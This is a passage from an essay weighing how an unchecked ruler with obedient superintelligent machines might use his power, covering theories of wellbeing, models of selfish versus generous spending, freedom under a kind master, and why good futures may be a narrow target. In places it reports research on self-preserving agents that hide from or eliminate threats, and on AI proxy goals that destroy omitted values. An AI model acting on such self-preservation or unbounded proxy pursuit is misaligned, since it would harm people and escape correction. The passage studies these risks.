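An order to look after people would do more good, but the machines would need a theory of what that means. If they used a hedonist theory, they might put everyone in an experience machine, including the many people who had refused. If they followed preferences, they would tell people the truth and then give them what they asked for. If they used an objective list of goods, they might withhold some comforts so that people still had something to achieve. Whichever theory they used, nobody could appeal to the ruler, so an oversight in his orders, such as leaving out digital minds, might never be corrected. He could reduce this danger by letting people amend his orders by vote, but that would return much of his power to them.

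A ruler who is about to become helpless for a million years has good reason to tell his machines to protect him at any cost. Ring and Orseau describe a similar incentive in agents that have something to lose because the environment can change their code. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best strategy as an agent whose only aim is to survive unchanged, because it gets the top reward as long as it stays unchanged. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and that it could become safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

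Under this order, other people count only as possible threats. If each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-trillion chance of harming the ruler in any given year, the total risk would be about 0.8% a year, and over a thousand years he would almost certainly come to harm. No sensible government would punish anyone for posing so small a risk, but machines whose only goal was his safety would have a reason to kill or confine everyone. All three theories condemn the killing, because it would deprive people of future pleasure, of what they want and of everything on an objective list. The theories disagree only about milder methods. For example, a hedonist might think that people kept in blissful sedation were doing well. The ruler could avoid most of this danger to others by ordering the machines to protect him without harming anyone, which would make him only slightly less safe if they were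 already far stronger than any attacker.

The theories disagree most about an order to convert everything to pleasure. Machines that carried it out would turn people, cities and eventually other solar systems into whatever produced the most enjoyment. Hedonism is a theory about what is good for each person, so it doesn't by itself recommend this. But *hedonistic utilitarians*, who want as much pleasure as possible in total, might consider the result close to the best feasible future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hedonistic utilitarian should not enter an experience machine while others remain outside, since he could do more good by persuading them to enter too. A ruler with obedient machines could order the conversion before entering an experience machine himself.

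Most people alive at the time would presumably object, so the conversion would frustrate their preferences. The machines could first edit those preferences, or create new beings who wanted only pleasure, but preference theorists disagree about whether either would make the result good. Objective-list theories usually count friendship, achievement and knowledge as goods alongside pleasure. The new world would have an enormous amount of pleasure but no friendship or achievement, and little knowledge.

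Even on the hedonistic utilitarian view, the machines would have to know what pleasure is. *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited* considers whether one kind of brain activity makes every enjoyable experience pleasant, or whether the pleasures of music, drink and sport differ in their underlying physiology. The evidence so far suggests that their physiology is quite similar. If so, the machines might mass-produce only the brain tissue that makes experiences enjoyable. But nobody knows whether that tissue would feel anything without the rest of the brain. If it didn't, the machines would have destroyed everyone and produced no pleasure.

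## How much a mostly selfish ruler would leave for everyone else

A ruler who never withdraws into artificial pleasure and bears nobody ill will may still care far more about himself than about anyone else. The main reason to expect him to treat others well is that he would have to give up very little to do so. One person can use only so much, a point Herd makes by asking how many galaxies one person could enjoy alone. The ruler would soon have everything he wanted for himself, and if he had even slight goodwill towards other people, he would then use most of what remained to benefit them.

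The argument relies on *diminishing marginal utility*, meaning that each extra unit of something is worth less to a person than the one before. In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the value of extra resources usually falls quickly for selfish wants and that it falls more slowly for concern for others. How much a ruler would give away depends heavily on the size of that difference.

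### Three ways to divide a fortune

Suppose a ruler controls *W* units of resources, where one unit is everything the world economy now produces in a year. He spends *s* on himself and *W* − *s* on others.

In the first case, every doubling of *s*, the amount he spends on himself, benefits him equally, so his personal benefit is ln(*s*). Each unit others receive is worth 0.001 to him, however much they already have. He therefore maximises ln(*s*) + 0.001(*W* − *s*), where *W* is the total he controls. An extra unit spent on himself adds about 1/*s*, which falls below 0.001 once *s* passes 1,000, so he stops there. If he has a million units, others get 99.9% of them, and if he has a billion, others get 99.9999%. With 1,000 units or fewer, he keeps everything. If he cared a thousand times less about others, he would keep up to a million units, but others would still get 99.9% of a billion.

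In the second case, his concern for others carries 1% of the total weight and diminishes as quickly as his concern for himself. He maximises 0.99 ln(*s*) + 0.01 ln(*W* − *s*). He does best when 0.99/*s* = 0.01/(*W* − *s*), which gives others exactly 1% of *W*. That share is the same whether he has a thousand units or a trillion.

In the third case, neither his concern for himself nor his concern for others has diminishing returns. Each unit of resources is worth 1 to him if he spends it on himself and a smaller amount, *c*, if he spends it on others. He therefore keeps everything, even if *c* is 0.99, however rich he becomes.

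In the opposite case, the ruler's selfish wants never diminish but his concern for others does, so others get a fixed amount and he keeps every further gain. That amount could still be generous. If it were 1,000 units a year, people would on average be about 1,000 times richer than they are now, even if it was a negligible fraction of what he owned.

Optimists who expect most resources to go to others need the first case to hold, but the second is more realistic. A person with ten million dollars gains less from another thousand than a poor person does, so concern for a fixed group of people should diminish as they become richer. Concern for others can stay constant only if there are always more beings to help, which means creating new ones once everyone alive has plenty.

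### Selfish wants without a ceiling

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that selfish wants need not diminish as they are met. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. He might want to keep collecting galaxies, or keep wanting more shrines to himself even though he knows they benefit nobody.

Some of these wants would waste more resources than others. On a view that adds up wellbeing, a galaxy of happy copies of the ruler might be worth a lot, because each copy would be a person who could enjoy his life, while a galaxy of shrines would be worth almost nothing.

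Satisfying a ruler's desire for rank might take a surprisingly small share of the world's wealth. A ruler who wanted to be a million times richer than each of eight billion subjects could keep about 0.01% of all wealth and divide the rest equally. But if he wanted the largest possible difference between his wealth and theirs, he would give them nothing, because anything he gave them would reduce that difference.

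As a ruler becomes richer, he spends a larger share of his resources on whichever want weakens most slowly as he satisfies it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this but add that the want could be ideological instead of selfish or kind. A ruler who valued each additional worshipper of his god as much as the last could spend nearly everything on producing worshippers.

### What billionaires do with their money

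We can partly check the argument against how very rich people behave. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. A 5% real return would give them $800 billion a year to spend without reducing their fortunes. They give away around $50 billion a year, about 6% of that return. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not much increase the share that people spend on others.

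American tax records suggest a higher figure. *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?* (Balkir, Saez and colleagues, 2025) matched the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns. From 2018 to 2020, this group gave away 11.4% of its income each year, counting its share of business profits as income, compared with 1.5% for the whole population. This is evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse's remark that wealth correlates very little with proportional giving.

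As a share of wealth, however, the difference was much smaller, with the richest group giving 0.6% a year and the whole population 0.3%. In 2025 the richest 0.0002% of American households owned 4.1% of all household wealth, making them about 20,000 times as rich as the average household. If most people were like the ruler in the first case, such a large difference in wealth should have led the richest to give away nearly everything they could spare. Their behaviour looks more like the second case, in which the share given away hardly changes.

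Balkir and colleagues treat the personal consumption of the rich as negligible compared with the growth of their fortunes. This supports the first half of the abundance argument, since billionaires seem to run out of things to buy for themselves. But most of what they didn't consume or pay in tax was added to their fortunes, and only a minority went to other people.

Some of that saving may be postponed giving. About 240 rich people have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to donate at least half their wealth. The pledge isn't legally binding, and the organisation that runs it doesn't disclose whether signatories have kept it, according to the blog post *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism?* Estates provide better evidence. When unmarried members of the *Forbes* group died, deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, removed 55% of their estates' declared value before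 tax. Annual figures leave out these gifts. But a ruler who expected to live for a million years would have little reason to make a will, and could postpone his gifts indefinitely.

Donations are also an imperfect measure of concern for others. American donors get tax relief and can put money into foundations they still control. Much of their giving goes to elite universities, art galleries and vanity projects. On the other hand, a founder who gives away shares may lose control of his company, a risk that a secure ruler would not face.

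A more important difference between billionaires and an all-powerful ruler is how much their giving could achieve. If billionaires gave away all $16 trillion, each person on Earth would get about $2,000, and most people would still not be rich. An all-powerful ruler might be able to make everyone rich with a tiny fraction of what he had. The evidence on giving is therefore a good reason to doubt that he would give *most* of his resources to others, but it doesn't help us much in predicting whether he would give the small share that might be enough.

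### Whether a small share would be enough

Herd accepts that the average person gives little to strangers, but says that very few give nothing. He argues that if the economy grew enormously, even 1% of it would provide more material wellbeing than people have ever had.

The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar calculation for American billionaires. If they spent 1% of their wealth on people in other countries, their fortunes would have to double 16 times, or grow about 65,000-fold, before that 1% could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. Wealth here is measured by what it can buy to meet human needs. This would take around 375 years if wealth grew by 3% a year, or eight years if it doubled every six months.

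Cousin_it doubts that people would be even this generous. He points to homelessness, which rich societies could largely prevent but don't, and argues that, judging by history, people are at best modestly good by nature. Homelessness does show that people can leave a problem unsolved when they could afford to solve it. But voters and officials also disagree about what would work and where to build, and a ruler with a superintelligent adviser would have fewer such obstacles.

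Herd is right that if the ruler gives 1%, everyone could live very well. The calculation doesn't apply if the ruler gives nothing, as happens when selfish wants never diminish and outweigh concern for others. It also assumes that "others" means people who already exist.

### Whether existing people would receive it

Existing people might not get even that 1%. The ruler might prefer new creatures of his own design, as cousin_it warns, or keep only the people he liked and discard the rest.

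Herd observes that powerful people usually care for children and pets. The example of pets is not entirely reassuring, though, since people have been kind to dogs partly because they spent thousands of years breeding them to be useful and lovable. There are now hundreds of millions of dogs but probably fewer than half a million wolves, which share their ancestry. A ruler who treated humans the same way might be fond of the humans he had changed but leave few unchanged.

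Replacement could also follow from a concern for wellbeing in general. Suppose it takes 100 units of resources to keep a human happy and one unit to run an equally happy digital mind. A ruler who cared only about total happiness would create 100 digital minds instead of supporting one human. So the ruler in the first case, who gives away nearly everything, might give existing people nothing. He could replace humans without killing anyone, by letting them grow old in comfort and have no more children. Some people who want as much wellbeing as possible might accept the result, but most people would think it a terrible loss.

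Existing people are safer with a ruler who cares about them in particular, and he would give up very little by leaving them alone. Earth intercepts less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. A ruler of the galaxy could therefore leave Earth to its inhabitants and lose roughly one part in 10²⁰ of the available starlight. Even a very slight attachment to humanity would be enough for him to think that worthwhile, but a ruler with no attachment would have no reason to give up even that much.

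A ruler might also keep existing people but try to remake them, believing this helps them. Cousin_it's examples are conversion therapy for gay people and the Soviet attempt to create a "New Soviet Man", a selfless citizen devoted to communism. In the three cases above, spending on re-education camps counts as spending on others, just as spending on hospitals does, so a more generous zealot would build more camps. Herd replies that a basically good ruler would see that controlling people's thoughts is evil. That may be true of most people with ordinary goodwill, but anyone ruled by an exception would have no recourse.

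### What abundance cannot provide

At best, the abundance argument gives good reason to expect material comfort under a ruler who has some goodwill towards existing people, because he would be giving up something he has in enormous quantities. But having more resources doesn't necessarily make it easier for him to grant them freedom, status or security.

A ruler who lets people criticise him or reject his religion loses some control over them, and he loses just as much whether he owns one planet or a billion. Abundance might help indirectly, because a ruler who wanted worshippers could create some elsewhere and leave existing people alone, if that satisfied him. Herd himself lists interference with individuals, projects and cultural movements among the risks, and suggests that it might seem a minor drawback in an otherwise utopian world.

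Gifts can also become a means of control. A commenter on the debate worried that well-meaning rulers would replace punishment with "incentives" that made life hell for people who refused to improve. Herd answered that nobody need suffer, since life could become more enjoyable as people behaved better, but he then doubted whether we should design incentives to change people at all. A person who owned nearly everything could shape almost anyone's behaviour through the conditions he attached to his gifts.

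Abundance does even less for people's status. The blog post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* says that slight redistribution and private charity might let the poor live like kings, but that something would still be wrong with a few immortal trillionaires owning most of the cosmos forever. People who want to be equals, or to achieve something that matters to society, would not get that from a larger allowance.

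Even a large gift would not be secure. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, an essay about who would keep their wealth after AI replaces human workers, observes that whoever enforces property rights can also redefine them. A subject's deeds to a planet would be worthless once the ruler's machines stopped enforcing them. The ruler could keep providing for people at almost no loss to himself, but he would also have almost nothing to lose by stopping.

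### Dependence on a kind master

Suppose the ruler stays generous and leaves people alone for as long as they live. According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, they would still not be free. His *Republicanism* (1997) revives a tradition from ancient Rome in which freedom means not having a master. One person *dominates* another if he can interfere in the other's choices as he pleases, even if he never does.

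Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him do as he likes. If freedom is only the absence of interference, the slave is free for as long as this lasts. Isaiah Berlin, who defended that view of freedom, accepted in 1958 that a liberal-minded despot could allow his subjects a great deal of it. Pettit thinks the slave is unfree the whole time, because he can do what he likes only while his master permits it. The slave also has reason to watch the master's moods, flatter him and avoid subjects that might annoy him. Everyone under an unchecked ruler would be in this position, and making them richer would not change it.

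The philosopher Matthew Kramer gives the counterexample of a gentle giant who could easily rule a village but wants only to live alone in a cave. If the giant is almost certain never to bother the villagers, it seems strange to say that his strength makes them unfree. Kramer thinks their freedom depends on how likely the giant is to interfere.

Pettit replies that people can make interference less likely in ways that clearly don't free them. A prisoner might charm his guard into opening the door, or learn to want only what the prison allows. If either made him free, people could free themselves by flattery or by giving up what they wanted. The change in wants matters especially here, because an all-powerful ruler could make his subjects want whatever he was willing to give them.

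In practice, Pettit and Kramer disagree only about a ruler whose goodwill is almost certain to last. If there is a real chance that he will change over thousands of years, his subjects lose some freedom on Kramer's view too.

Herd is less troubled by the loss of a political voice. He says people in democracies have little say in what happens and don't feel they have much, so losing it might not make their lives worse. A single vote almost never decides anything, but voters together can dismiss a government, and officials know this when they decide how to treat people. Under an unchecked ruler, people lose that collective power as well as their individual votes.

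Life under a kind ruler might still be good overall. Domination is one wrong among others, so someone could agree with Pettit and still prefer a long, comfortable life under such a ruler to poverty in a free country. Hedonists would count domination as bad only because of the anxiety it caused. For those who think domination is bad in itself, the remedy is to give people some power the ruler cannot take back, such as a court that his machines obey even when it rules against him. Wealth would not make that concession easier, because he would have to give up part of his unchecked power.

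## Why good outcomes are a narrow target, and why more options make it harder to hit

A ruler who wanted to give most of his resources away would still have to decide what to do with them. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a mostly great future to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew that navigates well will probably get there, and a crew that doesn't might still land by luck if the island is big enough. How well a ruler would steer depends on whether he reflects and acts on what he learns. His steering matters more if the island, meaning the range of futures that would score above 0.5, is small. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it is very small.

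### Flaws the inhabitants might not notice

Their common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion happy and free people, could lack most of the achievable value, even though it seems easy for a generous ruler to get right. Someone would have to make several choices on the way there, and a wrong one could cause that loss without making anyone unhappy.

The size of the population is one such choice. Suppose the hundred billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, and the same resources could support ten trillion people with a wellbeing of 10. On the *total view*, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times better. *Critical-level* views first subtract a fixed positive amount from each person's wellbeing. If that amount is 20, the smaller population scores 8 trillion and the larger one scores minus 100 trillion. Whichever population the ruler chooses, it is the worse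 option on one of these views. The people of the utopia would feel no loss either way, because they would not miss people who had never existed.

Digital minds raise a similar problem. In the utopia they hardly suffer, but humans might own them, as people own software now. They could then be content but still much worse off than they might have been. Owning them might also be wrong however they feel about it, and if switching one off amounts to killing it, an otherwise peaceful society could be killing on an enormous scale. Giving them full rights is also risky, because digital minds could multiply faster than humans and would soon outvote them. On views that give human values special importance, that could mean losing almost everything of value.

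The first wave of space settlement would claim nearly all the resources that anyone will ever have. If settlers keep whatever they reach first, a few people could end up with most of the universe. An equal division would give galaxies to people who have no use for them. Some environmentalists would prefer to leave other star systems untouched, but that would be a terrible waste on any view that values a planet of flourishing people above bare rock. An unchecked ruler would alone decide who gets these resources and whether to use them, perhaps within hours.

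Moorhouse and MacAskill support their case by pointing out that the present day is a catastrophe according to many moral outlooks. Opponents of abortion count over 70 million wrongful deaths a year. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and many religious people believe that most of humanity follows the wrong faith. If any of these outlooks is right, most people are living through a moral disaster without being much troubled by it. However, people argue loudly about all three issues, so these examples are better evidence that societies tolerate large flaws than that they fail to notice them.

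### The future as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how one flaw could remove most of a future's value by treating that value as the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. If four factors score 0.95 and the fifth scores 0.05, their average is 0.77, but their product is only 0.04. The same may be true of a single life. A person with good friends, plenty of money and severe depression is one problem away from an excellent life, but may be little better off than the average person.

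Suppose there are *N* factors, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The average factor is then ½, and the average future is worth (½)ᴺ. With five factors this is 1/32, or about 0.03. The median future scores below 0.01, less than the average, because a few excellent futures pull the average up. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48.

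These raw scores must be rescaled so that the best feasible future, the one at the 99.99th percentile, is worth 1. That future has a raw score of about 0.64 in this model, so a mostly great future needs a raw score above 0.32. Only about 0.6% of futures score that high.

### Whether the model assumes its conclusion

To a large extent, it does. The same calculation gives very different answers when one assumption changes:

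| How five factors determine value | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|
| Product of independent factors, each from 0 to 1 | 0.6% |
| Average of the same factors | 62% |
| Product of independent factors, each from 0.8 to 1 | 95% |
| Product of factors from 0 to 1 that always have equal scores | 13% |

The target is narrow mainly because the model multiplies factors that often score badly. If value is a product, a very happy world with no freedom is worthless, though many people would say it is only worse than a world with freedom. The result also depends on how independent the factors are, especially when one person rules. The same ruler, with the same character and the same adviser, would decide about population, digital minds and space, so his decisions might well be good or bad together. That would make both a mostly great future and a future that fails on every count more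 likely.

The result also depends on how finely someone divides the factors. Splitting happiness into joy and contentment, each with its own score from 0 to 1, would halve the average value of the future without changing anything about the world. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical forum post, says that with hundreds of factors the average future could be worth around 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, though 67 factors would be enough. The post says MacAskill understates this implication, which would make improving the future astronomically more important than surviving, but it could equally be a reason to distrust the model.

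The post's main objection is that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, yet a ruler could easily produce a future worse than extinction, for instance by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe or punishing wrongdoers excessively. Letting the factors run from −1 to 1 would not fix this, because two negative factors have a positive product, so a future that was terrible in two ways would count as good. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep their argument focused, and that they did not think such futures very unlikely.

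The model illustrates what a narrow target would be like, but it can't establish that the target is narrow, because that depends on which moral views are plausible.

### Which moral views make the target narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view *fussy* if it implies that mostly-great futures would be very rare, perhaps under 1%, in a world where people tried no harder than today to bring about the best outcomes. An *easygoing* view implies that they would be common.

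On *linear* views, twice as many resources, used equally well, produce twice as much value. Total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing, is the standard example. Around 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth of the best feasible future. To come close to that future, the ruler would also have to use the galaxies for nearly the best purpose. If the best use of a galaxy produces 100 times as much value as an ordinary good use, a ruler who put 40% of the galaxies to the best use and the rest to ordinary good ones would achieve only about 41% of the best feasible value.

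The gap between the best use and an ordinary one could be that large. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Neither is strong evidence, since Russell was probably exaggerating and it is unclear what it means to remember one feeling as twice as intense as another. But Russell and the respondents all had human brains, and nobody knows how much better the experiences of a deliberately designed mind could be.

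Setting an upper limit on value may not make the target wider. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which is probably vast and full of other civilisations, everything humanity could do adds only a tiny fraction of the total. Diminishing returns barely show over such a small range, just as a short stretch of a long curve looks straight, so a view with this limit is linear in practice.

A view that puts a low ceiling on the value humanity itself adds is more promising, but the result depends on how bad things count. One approach is to put a ceiling of 1 on the value of good things and a floor of −1 on the value of bad things, then add the two. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star scores 0.5, and an equal quantity of bad things scores −0.5. The reachable universe has roughly 10²² stars. If a civilisation filled all of them and only one part in 10²² was bad, it would contain a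 whole star system's worth of bad things and score at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. To score higher, a ruler would have to eliminate suffering almost completely.

The other approach subtracts the bad from the good first and applies the ceiling afterwards. This makes the target wide, since a civilisation with far more good than bad can come close to the ceiling even if the bad is considerable. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that tiny differences then count for too much. On this approach, a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million galaxies of equally weighty bad things is no better than extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great.

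### How rare wide-target views are

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that good outcomes are a wide target only on a narrow range of moral views, and that those views are not very plausible. Besides the problem of tiny differences, a view that counts only the value humanity adds can rank one option above another that has a better chance of reaching every level of total value. If such a view also sets no limit on how bad an outcome can be, it can favor extinction over a small risk of a terrible future.

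The views that make the target narrow also have strange implications. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. On the view that adds up good and bad separately, one miserable star system is enough to spoil an otherwise happy universe. Someone who finds these conclusions harder to accept than the problem of tiny differences has good reason to keep the view that the target is wide. Most of the formulas give a narrow target, but this is weak evidence that the target is narrow, because a person can be more confident in one view than in all the others combined.

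Like the scale itself, the comparison leaves out views that can't rank every pair of prospects consistently, and many people hold such views. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described someone who only needs their own corner of the universe to be as they like it and the rest to be free of moral horrors. That person could consider a future great even if others controlled almost all of it. Moorhouse thought such views might be less tenable than they look but were "not totally doomed". The target would be fairly wide for such a person if the ruler left people alone and committed no atrocities elsewhere.

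Someone who can't decide between views might average their scores. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with equal confidence in three views, one on which common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 and two on which it scores 0.8. The average is about 0.53, which would make the utopia mostly great. But they reject this method because it seems to give absurd results when we learn that the universe is larger than we thought. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was over a billion times larger, and anyone averaging in this way should then have given linear views less than a billionth of their former weight in ordinary decisions. The methods they find more plausible give linear views more influence, which narrows the target again, but they don't claim to know which method is right.

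The argument gives strong reason to think that, on some moral views worth taking seriously, a future could be delightful and still lose most of the value it could have had. The case that this is true on nearly every plausible view is weaker.

### Why more options magnify a disagreement

The main theories of wellbeing all favour curing malaria, but they disagree sharply once a ruler can design new minds. Suppose a hedonist gives curing a disease 10 points and better schools 5, while someone who values only knowledge and achievement gives the cure 9 and the schools 8. Both would choose the cure. Now suppose the ruler can also create minds in permanent bliss who know nothing, or brilliant scientists who feel nothing. The hedonist gives the blissful minds 1,000 points and the scientists none, and the other person does the reverse. If the hedonist rules, he will pass over the cure, which they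 both liked, for something the other person considers worthless. Their values haven't changed, but their disagreement, which didn't affect the choice between the cure and the schools, now determines what the ruler does.

### Choosing the best of a million options

The same thing can happen to a ruler whose values are nearly right. Suppose he scores his options by his own judgement and ranks them by score. Suppose also that the scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the options' true values, and that both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

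If the best option has an expected true value of *m*, his favourite has an expected true value of 0.9*m*, so he falls short by 0.1*m* on average. With 100 options, *m* is about 2.51 standard deviations and the shortfall is 0.25. With a million options, *m* is about 4.86 and the shortfall is 0.49.

So far this gives little reason to fear having more options. What he chooses improves from 2.26 to 4.38, and he still gets 90% of the best available, although his shortfall from what someone with perfect judgement would have chosen doubles.

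The share falls if value grows by multiplication, as in the product model. If each standard deviation represents a tenfold increase in value, a shortfall of 0.25 standard deviations typically leaves him with 10⁻⁰·²⁵, or about 56%, of the best value, and a shortfall of 0.49 leaves him with about a third. He is still far better off in absolute terms, but he has fallen below the "mostly great" threshold.

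Errors are much more dangerous when they have *heavy tails*, meaning that a few are enormous. Suppose the ruler judges almost every option perfectly, but one in 10,000 has a hidden flaw that makes him overrate it. The size of this error follows an exponential distribution with an average of 34 standard deviations. The correlation between his judgement and true value is still 0.9. With 100 options, there is a 99% chance that none is flawed, and on average he gets about 99% of the best available value. With a million options, about 100 are flawed, and his favourite will almost certainly be the one he overrates most. Its true value is close to average, so he gets less than 1% of the best available value.

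In this case, having more options also makes the outcome worse in absolute terms. Nobody knows whether a ruler's errors would be like this, but Dai assumes they might be when worrying about an AI that searches billions of possibilities for the one its owner likes most. People have had no practice at judging galaxies full of designed minds, and could be wildly wrong about some of them.

### What happens to a value that the ruler leaves out

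A ruler may also give his machines a goal that omits something valuable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about how much harm this can do. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine pursues a stand-in goal that covers only some of them.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and judges the website by the sum of its scores on all four. No score can go below zero, and because users' attention is limited, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the designer tells the machine to improve only revenue and engagement. The total rises at first, and might reach 20 when all four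 scores are 5. But the machine keeps going until revenue and engagement are both about 7.07 and the other two are zero, which leaves a total of about 14.1, lower than at the start.

The general theorem needs several assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- The machine's goal always rises with the attributes it covers. It leaves out at least one and never changes, and the machine pursues it as far as possible.
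- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This usually holds if each attribute has diminishing returns or rising costs.

Under these assumptions, if an attribute omitted from the machine's goal can get bad enough, the machine will eventually push the world's value below any given level, however low. A ruler who told his machines to maximise health and happiness forever, but forgot to include freedom, could lose far more from the lack of freedom than he gained in health and happiness.

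The assumption that attributes compete is open to dispute. A commenter on the online post *On the fragility of values* points out that people today produce huge amounts of carbon dioxide without trying to. A valuable thing could survive in the same way, as a by-product of something the ruler does want. This is plausible as long as the easiest way to get what he wants also produces the valuable thing. But each new technology may give him a way to get what he wants without the by-product, just as machines would remove his need for healthy workers.

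Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues a related point without the mathematics, that losing any one of several human values would destroy almost all the worth of the future. In one of his examples, a mind with nearly all human values, but without our dislike of repetition, might find a single best experience and replay it until the end of time. In another, a mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody enjoyed.

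Yudkowsky's examples remove a value altogether, which is different from giving it slightly the wrong weight. Suppose a ruler divides his resources between happiness and freedom, giving a share *x* to one and 1 − *x* to the other, and the true value of the result is √(*x*(1 − *x*)). An equal split is best, with a value of 0.5. If he cares a little too much about happiness and gives it 60%, the value is 0.49, a loss of only 2%. Giving it 90% loses 40%, and giving it everything loses all the value. These percentages are the same however rich he becomes. *On the fragility of values* similarly concludes that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out in full, and that the fragile part is defining them.

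A human ruler would presumably include boredom, love and consciousness automatically, so he is less likely than a machine to leave out something obvious. He is more likely to omit something he has never considered or doesn't believe in, such as the interests of digital minds. The calculation also assumes that the first small amount of each good is worth a lot. On a linear view, it is worth no more than any later amount, and a ruler who slightly overrates the second-best use of galaxies might put all of them to that use.

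### Aiming at the target and holding back

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Almost every arrangement of wood, cloth and metal will stay on the ground, but the Wright brothers found one that flew in 1903 because they were looking for it. More options also helped them, as light petrol engines gave them a source of power that earlier inventors had lacked. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people can still be likely to hit a narrow target if something guides them towards it.

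But the Wrights knew what flying was, and they could see when a glider crashed. A ruler who chooses the wrong population size, or mistreats digital minds that never complain, may get no sign of the mistake, and could become extremely good at achieving a slightly wrong goal.

He could instead optimise less hard. In the example with hidden flaws, suppose he picks at random from the 1% of options he likes best, rather than taking his favourite. His chance of picking a flawed one falls below 1%, and on average he gets about 54% of the best available value instead of less than 1%. If his errors follow a bell curve, however, the same caution reduces what he gets from 90% to 49%. Caution protects him against a kind of error that he can't see, but he gives up some value whether or not he needs that protection.

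In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) support this strategy with a mathematical model of an AI that has a fixed goal and cares only about outcomes. A robot that acts at random will probably just fall over and do little harm, but a superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. Marklund and colleagues prove, under certain conditions, that a highly capable AI avoids catastrophe only if its goal contains enough information about what its designer wants. The goal needs more information when safe outcomes are rarer. It also needs more when any particular outcome is less likely to be achievable, because it must then pick out many alternatives. The researchers think the amount needed in realistic cases would be impossibly large.

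They also prove that even a goal with very little of this information can do better than inaction if the AI pursues it only gently, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". This shows that some suitable goal and amount of effort exist, but a ruler would still have to find them. They probably also overestimate how much information is needed, since their main proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no clue about any other. They acknowledge this and extend the proof to clusters of similar outcomes. But people generalise more widely than that. For example, someone who knows that torture is bad on Earth can infer that it would be bad on Mars.

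Regular correction is another way to hold back. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their machine can keep improving things if the person updates its goal often enough, each time choosing the attributes that matter most then. The machine must not waste resources or change the world faster than the person can react. They can guarantee the best possible outcome if it also leaves every unmentioned attribute alone, though they admit that such a machine would be hard to build. A ruler who relies on regular correction has to notice what is getting worse and care about it. If he sees nothing wrong with owning digital minds, he won't add their interests to the goal, however often he reviews it.

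A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* asked why anyone should aim for a near-best future when they will probably miss it. The reader preferred to help society move reliably towards better futures, even if it ends up somewhere very good rather than near-best. Moorhouse had already warned in the same thread against thinking of low-scoring futures as barren. A world worth 0.00001 on the scale could still contain real joy and be vastly better than ours.

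Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, which criticizes another of MacAskill's ideas, goes further. It argues that true value comes from people working out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that a planner can't assemble it from a map of possible experiences. If so, a ruler who imposed even the ideal future would lose something by imposing it. People who think a life of bliss is good regardless of how it came about will not accept this. But a ruler unsure of his own values has a practical reason to let people try different ways of living, since he may learn from them what he has left out.

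The case for caution is weakest on linear views, where stopping at common-sense utopia loses nearly all possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe plan, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction, with an ambitious plan that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If they average moral views in the simple way described above, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. If they instead compare views in pairs, starting from outcomes whose value both views seem to agree on, the ambitious plan is far better than the safe one.

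A ruler would not have to make that choice quickly. The expansion of the universe carries only a few of the 20 billion reachable galaxies out of range each year, so he would lose less than one in a million of them by waiting a thousand years. He could spend that time improving life on Earth and leave the rest of the universe alone until he had a better idea of what to do with it.

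## One ruler compared with a small group or many powers

If a single ruler doesn't notice his own mistakes, nobody else can correct them. When several people share power, they may be able to stop the worst mistakes, and one of them may care about something the others would overlook. They may also fight, threaten one another, or neglect things that all of them want but none will provide alone. How much sharing power helps depends on how the holders make decisions and how much they differ.

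### Protection against the worst member

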